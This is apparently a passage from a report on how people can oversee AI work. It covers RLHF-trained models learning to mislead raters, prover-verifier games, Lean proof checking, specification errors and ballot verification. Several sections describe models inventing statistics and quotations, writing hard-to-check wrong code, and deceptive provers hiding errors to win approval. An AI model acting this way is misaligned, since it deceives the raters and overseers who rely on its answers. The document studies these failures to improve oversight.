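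Training on raters' judgements rewards answers that raters are likely to accept, which may not be the correct answers developers want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If raters tend to accept wrong answers that are long, confident or flattering, such answers earn high scores, and training makes them more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which people's preferences bias the reward in this way and make the trained model agree with users too readily.

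### Higher approval with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and raters accept 90% of the correct answers. They accept 20% of the wrong answers if the model states them plainly, and 70% if it adds an invented statistic. Training on the raters' judgements teaches the model to invent a statistic when it can't answer correctly, which raises the number of accepted answers from 62 to 82 while the number of correct answers stays at 60.

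| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 82% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 13% | 34% |

A developer who looked only at the approval rate would think the model had improved a great deal.

In this example, replacing a plainly wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by 70 percentage points, while adding an invented statistic to the wrong answer raises it by only 50, so the model should learn to give correct answers where it can. On questions it cannot answer, inventing a statistic is the only way to score higher. If raters accepted invented statistics as often as correct answers, the model would gain nothing by being right. The extent to which training misleads people therefore depends on both what the model can learn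 and what raters fail to notice.

### Raters who tried as hard and did worse

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could look at the text. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

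The rewards used in training were computed automatically, not given by these raters. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. People in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

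The table shows how training changed the raters' overall approval and their false acceptance. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
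| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in programming, although the raters put in no less effort. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

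The programmers' tests had become an unreliable way to tell whether a program was correct. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on testing.

On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and picked quotations that seemed to support its answer. It also contradicted itself less. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which raters noticed. Looking for contradictions is one of the few checks people can do without knowing the subject, and training on approval seems to have made that check less useful.

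For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, led the models to mislead people.

Reading the model's internal activity didn't help either. A detector that used this activity did little better than chance on these programs, although it had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

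These raters were not novices, and Wen and colleagues had also dismissed applicants who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model said. Less skilled raters might be easier to mislead, but they didn't test this.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of this result. They found that the code for the reading task did not give the reward model the text that the questions were about, so its scores could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

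The model in training was given only the beginning of each text, usually less than a tenth of it. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that this was too little to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. Because the model couldn't answer most of the questions, it had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

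They then corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena ratings. They gave both models the whole text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but cut the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the whole text to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had when they repeated the original experiment. The new model or the new instructions must have made the difference, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

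Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long text. They also said that cutting long texts is common in training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the text is not among them, but most readers would miss this.

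The reply is only partly convincing. Judges in the earlier debate experiments couldn't read the stories either, but software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such check, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one.

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human approval clearly gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train models on ratings from annotators hired to judge answers.

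Their correction also leaves open whether the model's remaining mistakes became more convincing, because they did not repeat the part of the study with human raters. This can happen even as a model becomes more accurate. If accuracy in the example above had risen from 60% to 75%, raters would still have accepted about 18 wrong answers after training, compared with 8 before.

The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this experiment but would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after the AI was trained, though ten people is a small sample and the reward came from a simulated rater.

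The 24-point increase is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. It is better evidence about a special case, in which the model usually can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish true arguments from false ones. It is still notable that the trained model misled people who had the whole text. If non-expert raters judge work they can't check, their ratings could also fail to distinguish true arguments from false ones. But a very capable model may be able to find the right answer, and training would then favor that answer only if raters accepted it more often than a convincing wrong one.

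*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's responses that received the highest satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording.

### A game that rewards clear solutions

If developers have an answer key, they can reward correct answers directly, without using raters. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. It began solving each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended with the right answer. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve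 legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged these solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to be both correct and easy to check. They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The training repeats the following steps.

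1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions, and software uses the answer key to label them.
2. The verifier learns from these labels to score how likely a solution is to be correct.
3. The prover practises two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a deceptive prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
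4. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the examples used to train a fresh verifier for the next round.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next, and the deceptive prover has to find another.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover correctly calculated that Shawna was 9 but then gave five times 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the third-round solution is right, so a reader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake.

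Kirchner and colleagues tested the helpful prover's solutions on 75 people, later excluding four who did no better than chance. The raters had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. They judged solutions from later rounds of training faster and more accurately than those from early rounds. By the end of training, they judged the prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from solutions written by people. The game therefore made the model more accurate while leaving its work about as easy to check as it had been at the start.

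The model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, scoring about 60% compared with about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Accuracy may have fallen so much because the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A person solving a hard problem usually makes rough notes first and writes a clean solution later. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a separate model to write the clean solution. They also worried that training the reasoning itself to be easy to follow might teach a model to hide its intentions.

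In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to get the right answer, then stopped changing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. A deceptive translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier learns to spot them over repeated rounds.

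| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which preserved nearly all of the accuracy. This result is less impressive because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair. Kim and Lee note that the prover in their version of that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another major cause of its low accuracy.

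Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, which is what matters for oversight. They observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, and printed some examples. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the honest translator wrote that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and answered 168. The deceptive translator wrote the same two steps but answered 126.

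The correct solution leaves out the step that distinguishes it from the wrong one, adding 42 to 126. The sum is easy, but a reader has to notice that it is missing. To someone who reads only the written steps, the wrong solution may even look tidier, because its answer matches its last line. In a harder subject, a non-expert might not be able to supply the missing step.

Translation also treats the solver's right and wrong answers the same way, and 43% of this solver's answers were wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when an answer is wrong, the honest translator has the same task as the deceptive one, which is to get the verifier to accept it. In these cases, the system is safe only if the verifier is hard to fool.

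### Small models as stand-ins for people

Training a model to write solutions that a small model can easily check helps non-experts only if people also find those solutions easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues' main result is encouraging because their raters improved even though no person took part in the training. Both a small model and a person with 45 seconds can check a solution more easily when it sets out its steps in order.

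The resemblance seems to depend on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover filled its solutions with repetitive sentences about defining useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model can't check the work at all, and that a deceptive prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. They can't rule out that different training settings would have helped. Even so, a developer who wants a model to produce work that people can check can't assume that any small model will work as the verifier.

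A small model can also learn to judge solutions by their style. Kirchner and colleagues found that in early rounds a very small model could easily tell whether the helpful or the deceptive prover had written a solution. Since the helpful prover was usually right, the verifier could do well by recognising its style, without checking any mathematics. The difference in style faded in later rounds under the reward the researchers preferred, but persisted under another.

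The evidence is much weaker on whether people can resist deception. The incorrect solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to fool anyone. Kirchner and colleagues showed people deceptive solutions only in a pilot study with ten raters, who became worse at judging them as the rounds progressed. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

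A decline would not be surprising, because the verifier trains on the deceptive prover's latest solutions after every round, while a person reading the finished solutions has had no such training. As Zhang and colleagues note, researchers have used these games mainly to train models, which leaves open how reliably people can check the answers afterwards. Raters might do better if they first practised on deceptive solutions and learned which ones had fooled them.

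Kirchner and colleagues' raters also differed from non-experts checking specialist work, because they lacked time more than ability. Most adults can solve school mathematics problems given a few minutes. A clear layout saves time, but it can't give someone the knowledge of biology needed to notice that a drug trial used the wrong control group.

Both versions of the game also need an answer key for training, which is easy to get for school mathematics but hard for the questions on which people most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write clearly on many subjects with known answers would also write clearly on subjects without them, but they trained on only one subject. For claims that people can state formally, a proof-checking program could replace the small verifier. For other claims, a useful experiment would give people honest and deceptive translations of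 problems they couldn't solve however much time they had, and measure how many wrong answers they accept.

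## Machine-checked proofs and what a person must still read

Some claims are precise enough for a program to check every step of their proofs. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking such proofs. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a claim in Lean's formal language, then writes a proof of it as code. For example, the claim might be that two even numbers always add up to an even number. This claim depends on the definition of an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. To prove the claim, the person or AI system writes the two numbers as k + k and m + m, then rearranges their sum as (k + m) + (k + m), which fits the definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, from Lean's rules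 or from theorems it has already accepted.

The programs that search for proofs can be full of bugs, and so can an AI system's reasoning, but the kernel checks every step of the proofs they produce, unlike the conference organiser's random checks. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this as a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. Someone who can't follow a line of the proof can still run the checker and learn whether the proof is valid.

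*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions. A machine can answer the first, "Is it a theorem?", by checking that the proof follows the rules. A person has to answer the second, "What theorem is it?", because that means comparing the formal statement with what someone had in mind. They can skip the proof, however long it is, but they have to read the statement, any assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions.

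### How one definition weakens a theorem

Suppose the organiser asks an AI system for a schedule and a Lean proof that no speaker has to be in two places at once. The formal statement is that the schedule contains no clashes. Two sessions are defined as clashing if they have the same speaker and starting time.

The schedule puts Alice in Room 1 from 10:00 to 11:00 and in Room 2 from 10:30 to 11:30. Under the definition, this is not a clash, so Lean accepts the proof. The theorem is true, but weaker than the one the organiser wanted. Checking the proof again wouldn't reveal this, because the proof is correct. The definition should say that two sessions clash if they have the same speaker and each starts before the other ends.

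A definition that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too loose. If the definition also counted two sessions as clashing when one ended at 11:00 and the next began at 11:00, many good schedules would contain clashes. The AI system would fail to prove that those schedules had none, and someone would probably ask why. Trying to prove a theorem can therefore expose a definition that makes the theorem false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove.

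The Xena Project, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a mathematical example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.

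### Running the checker

Running a proof checker can go wrong even when the mathematics is sound. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files, but the computer then ran out of memory. The check worked only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

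Lean's developers describe four increasingly strict checks in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

| Check | Problems it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Look for two blue check marks beside the theorem | A gap in this proof |
| List the axioms, the assumptions that the proof rests on | Gaps in earlier theorems, or assumptions that someone has added |
| Replay the stored proof with a separate tool | Code that adds a theorem without showing it to the kernel |
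| Run an isolated comparison, with an independent checker | Deliberate attempts to trick the checker or change the statement |

They treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommend the last check for them. That check requires a trusted copy of the statement, which the software compares with the one the AI system proved. A non-expert usually can't write that copy, so someone else has to.

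The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after the bug was reported, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) add that the bug could defeat even the strictest check. An independent checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one that Kumar could exploit at the same time. Using several checkers helps only if the same proof can't exploit bugs in all of them.

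### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to the Xena Project, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

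Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so formal proofs prevent this kind of error. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three resulted from one error. Even if the code made no difference, that error had a 55% chance of occurring in a manuscript without code.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not prove its main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the Xena Project found about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who assumed that it did would be wrong about one time in eight.

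In a newer case, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that there is a four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. But OpenAI's six papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which doesn't follow from the existence of one.

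Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written proof beside it may be wrong. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two proofs do not correspond. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct. Both groups can be right. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to reuse the written argument.

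Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But a person who knows Lean would usually spot the zero in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem easily.

### Reading 5,600 lines instead of 43 million

A formal proof can save people a lot of reading, as Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups shows. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce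 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The machine check exposed many errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that this proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

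Knowing what Axiom proved requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project. But few people understand the objects these lines define, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard writes that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

This evidence guards well against only some errors. If someone defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, in a way that excluded the real one, a simple group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. But if the wrong definition covered the real Monster and many other groups, the list would include too much and the theorem would be easier to prove. The organiser's loose definition of a clash had the same problem, and only someone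 who reads the definitions can rule it out.

Pollack expected that reading a formal statement would be no harder than reading an ordinary one if mathematicians shared libraries of trusted definitions. Lean has such a library, Mathlib. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis. A non-expert can rely on those. If Mathlib doesn't state a claim, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches it, because anyone can write an unrelated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Mathlib also lacks many advanced definitions, so stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 additional lines of code.

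The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman would claim to know a result is true only after studying it personally. This is a reasonable standard for a mathematician, but an overseer who has to accept or reject a claim only needs to be right. The overseer also relies on a narrower authority than before, trusting the checker and whoever read the definitions instead of trusting experts to have followed 15,000 pages.

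### Programs that meet the wrong specification

People can also use Lean to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Such a proof covers every possible input, which testing can't. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression program, in Lean and then proved the new code correct.

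Whether a program is correct depends on its specification. If the specification for a compression program requires only that decompressing a compressed file give back the original, a program that leaves every file unchanged meets it but saves no space. A user would soon notice that the files weren't getting smaller, but not that the specification lacked a requirement about, say, who may read the files.

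*AuXSpec* (2026) shows how such errors can remain after a proof succeeds. One of its authors, who knew Lean, compared 300 formal specifications with the descriptions they were meant to express. The researchers found 14 wrong specifications, nine of them through this review alone. For each of those nine, they had already proved that the specification agreed with a second version that a computer could run. Both versions contained the same mistake, so the proofs succeeded.

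### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

*Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can say for certain whether a specification matches what the user wants. So it matters how well people can judge specifications.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether 86 Python programmers could judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test a function's output. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion. Half the assertions were wrong, meaning they would reject some correct output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5.

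One of the paper's examples shows why this is hard. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI-written assertion says that if the function answers yes, then some pair of unequal numbers in the list must be closer than the limit. This sounds right, but it has two faults:

- It ignores equal numbers. If the list is 5, 5, 9 and the limit is 1, the function should answer yes, because the two 5s are zero apart, but the assertion rejects that answer.
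- It tests nothing when the function answers no, so a function that always answered no would pass.

Running the function on a list with two equal numbers would expose the first fault. The second fault is more dangerous for a formal proof, because it makes the specification easier to meet. Kaufman and colleagues also asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion captured what the function does. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertion could catch.

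Some assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining what they checked, but overall the comments did not help the programmers judge the assertions. When a comment was inaccurate, the programmers were less accurate than when it was accurate, and more confident than when there was no comment. When ten other developers thought aloud, they often compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This can miss an error in a condition that looks harmless, such as the word "unequal".

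Other studies had more positive results for plain language, but they did not measure how many errors people missed. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed plain-language specifications that an AI model had drawn from food-safety law. They left 105 comments, 64 of which pointed out a possible problem, and everyone found at least three. This shows that people can engage with such specifications. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications written by several tools and gave one tool's work good marks for accuracy. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors people catch.

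Concrete examples seem more promising for non-experts, because the reader judges a specific case instead of a general rule. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes Alloy, a tool that generates examples a specification allows or forbids and draws them as diagrams. If a university wants only students to enrol in courses, but its specification mistakenly lets teachers enrol too, Alloy could show a teacher enrolled in a course. A registrar who can't read the specification can see that this is wrong. But the study tested how well AI models write such examples and didn't test how well people judge them.

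The organiser could use the same method. Anyone would say that Alice's two sessions clash, but the faulty definition treats them as compatible. The difficulty is finding that example, since the organiser could approve a hundred others without discovering the fault. Software could look for it by writing several plausible definitions and searching for schedules on which they give different results. None of these studies measured how often people who can't program catch a wrong specification, so someone should test this method on them, with errors planted in the specifications.

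### Claims that a proof cannot settle

A claim can have a machine-checked proof only if someone can write down exactly what would make it true. This is possible for most of mathematics and many claims about software. Other claims can be written this way only partly.

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule works | No speaker has overlapping sessions | Whether speakers have time to walk between rooms |
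| The agent's script is safe to run | It deletes nothing outside one folder | Whether the owner still wants anything in that folder |
| The bridge is strong enough | A model of the bridge stays within set limits | Whether the model resembles the real bridge |
| The research plan is wise | The costs add up to less than the budget | Whether the question is worth the money |

The bridge illustrates a limit that Pollack describes. Any formal claim about a physical object is a claim about a model of it, and no model is complete. Once the proof is done, the uncertainty lies in the model, which engineers can test against measurements.

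Nothing similar is available for the research plan. People could define a "wise" plan as one that meets ten conditions, and Lean could confirm that a plan meets them, but people would disagree about the conditions for the same reasons they disagree about the plan. The same goes for the safety judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe, such as how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about another.

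## Checks made by a few on behalf of many

Most people who rely on a Lean proof will never read its definitions. They don't need to, as long as a few capable people have read them and would speak up about a mistake. Most people never check elections, web certificates or company accounts either. Those systems are secure because some people do check and can raise an alarm.

### Voters who don't read their ballots

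Many American voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen machine that prints a paper ballot with the voter's choices. The voter is supposed to read the printout before putting it in a scanner. Malicious software could print a different candidate from the one the voter chose, and only the voter can catch the change, because a recount would use the same incorrect paper ballot.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock election in which 241 participants used real voting machines modified to introduce an error into every printout. Without any prompting, 40% of participants looked at their printed ballots and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. A sign above the scanner telling voters to verify their ballots did not help, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election,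 exposing voting machine flaws* (2020). Participants reported errors more often when poll workers told them aloud to review the printout, and when they had a written list of the candidates they were supposed to vote for. Bernhard and colleagues doubted that even these improvements would protect a close election.

Checking a printed ballot is easy. When an experiment required people to look for changes on their printed ballots, they made four errors in 1,440 contests (Kortum, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, 2022). *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports an earlier experiment, which found that most voters can verify their ballots but most don't. In a real polling place, half the voters didn't inspect their ballots at all, and the rest looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds (Appel,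 *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*). Unlike the users of encrypted email, who failed at a check they didn't understand, these voters understood the check but mostly didn't start it.

An attacker who wants to change the result has to alter many ballots, though. If each altered ballot has a probability r of leading to a report, and voters notice independently of each other, the probability of at least one report from m altered ballots is

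1 − (1 − r)^m.

With r = 0.066 and 50 altered ballots, this comes to about 97%. A check can therefore be very likely to produce an alarm even when more than nine in ten people fail it.

### Why one report is not enough

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. A voter who complains that a machine changed their vote may have touched the wrong name or misremembered their choice, and because voting is secret, nobody else saw what they pressed. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that voters cannot prove the machine changed their votes, and that officials who believed them could not correct the result. Officials can give the person who complained a new ballot, but they cannot tell which of the ballots already cast were altered without the voter noticing.

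Some voters will inevitably complain by mistake. Suppose 10,000 people vote on these machines and one in 1,000 does so, a rate invented for illustration. An honest election would then produce about ten complaints, so officials can't treat a single complaint as proof of fraud. If they wait for 20 complaints before investigating, they will rarely investigate an honest election, but they will also miss most small attacks.

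| Altered ballots | Genuine reports expected | Chance of at least one genuine report | Chance of 20 or more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 3.3 | 97% | 5% |
| 200 | 13.2 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 500 | 33 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Changing 50 votes from one candidate to another moves the margin by 100, which can decide a local race. For an attack of that size, the chance of detection falls from 97% to 5% if officials need enough complaints to distinguish fraud from ordinary mistakes. The attacker can lower it further by choosing whose ballots to alter. The 6.6% figure for r is an average, and r is probably lower in contests that voters care little about, which the software could target.

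Officials can also test the machines. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, looks for auditing procedures that would give election administrators confidence in the machines, so that voters can keep the benefits of an accessible touchscreen. For example, officials could cast test votes during the election and compare the printouts with what they entered. A test vote isn't secret, so officials can film it to prove what they pressed. If the software alters 5% of ballots at random, 59 test votes have a 95% chance of catching it, but if it alters only 0.5%, officials need 598 for the same chance. Bernhard and colleagues write that such testing cannot rule out an attack. Malicious software might also detect a test, for instance if the tester moves through the screens at an unusual speed.

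Appel's preferred solution is hand-marked paper ballots. People make mistakes with a pen too, but each mistake affects only the ballot of the person who made it. With a ballot-marking device, the accuracy of everyone's vote depends on whether other voters read their own printouts.

The formula is not reassuring about a single irreversible act. When m is 1, the probability of a report is just r, or 6.6% for these voters. If an AI agent permanently deletes one family's photographs, other families can't catch the error for them, and a report the next morning comes too late. Reports from many users can still protect the next family if the company learns from them and fixes the agent. Reports of near misses are therefore worth collecting, but they don't replace a way to undo the deletion.

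### Any citizen, or an appointed overseer

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers that stored the votes only in electronic memory. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2009 that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that elections have to be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expertise. Technical safeguards and official approval of the machines could not, in the court's view, make up for the lack of such a check. The court let the election result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had made errors. It also did not rule out voting machines that record each vote in a second form, such as on paper.

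The ruling requires only that citizens be able to check an election. In a hand count, a few observers watch and nearly everyone else stays at home. People at home have some reason to trust the observers, because anyone who doubted them could have gone too, and a cheat can't know in advance who will turn up. The printed ballots show that the opportunity to check may achieve little in practice. Any voter can read their printout, but if 60% don't, their only protection is the checking done by the other 40%.

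The EU's AI Act instead relies on appointed overseers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias (overreliance on a system's output), and stop the systems if necessary. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two such overseers to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

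None of this was binding in December 2026. The duty begins in December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, such as those that rank job applicants, and in 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

Under the German standard, a voter doesn't have to trust an official's expertise, while under the EU standard, a job applicant has to trust an overseer whom the employer selected. The applicant may have a right to an explanation of the decision under another article of the Act, but people often can't verify an explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that Article 14 is unclear about how much the overseer has to understand. Being aware of automation bias also offers little protection. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right, yet researching the answers still made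 them more confident in the wrong ones.

But nobody could apply the German standard as it stands to most AI systems. Anyone can follow the essential steps of a hand count, while even experts can't follow the steps by which a large language model ranks job applicants. The standard could still apply to parts of the process. For example, an applicant could check that the system had the right dates of employment and had received the whole application.

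### Public logs and the people who watch them

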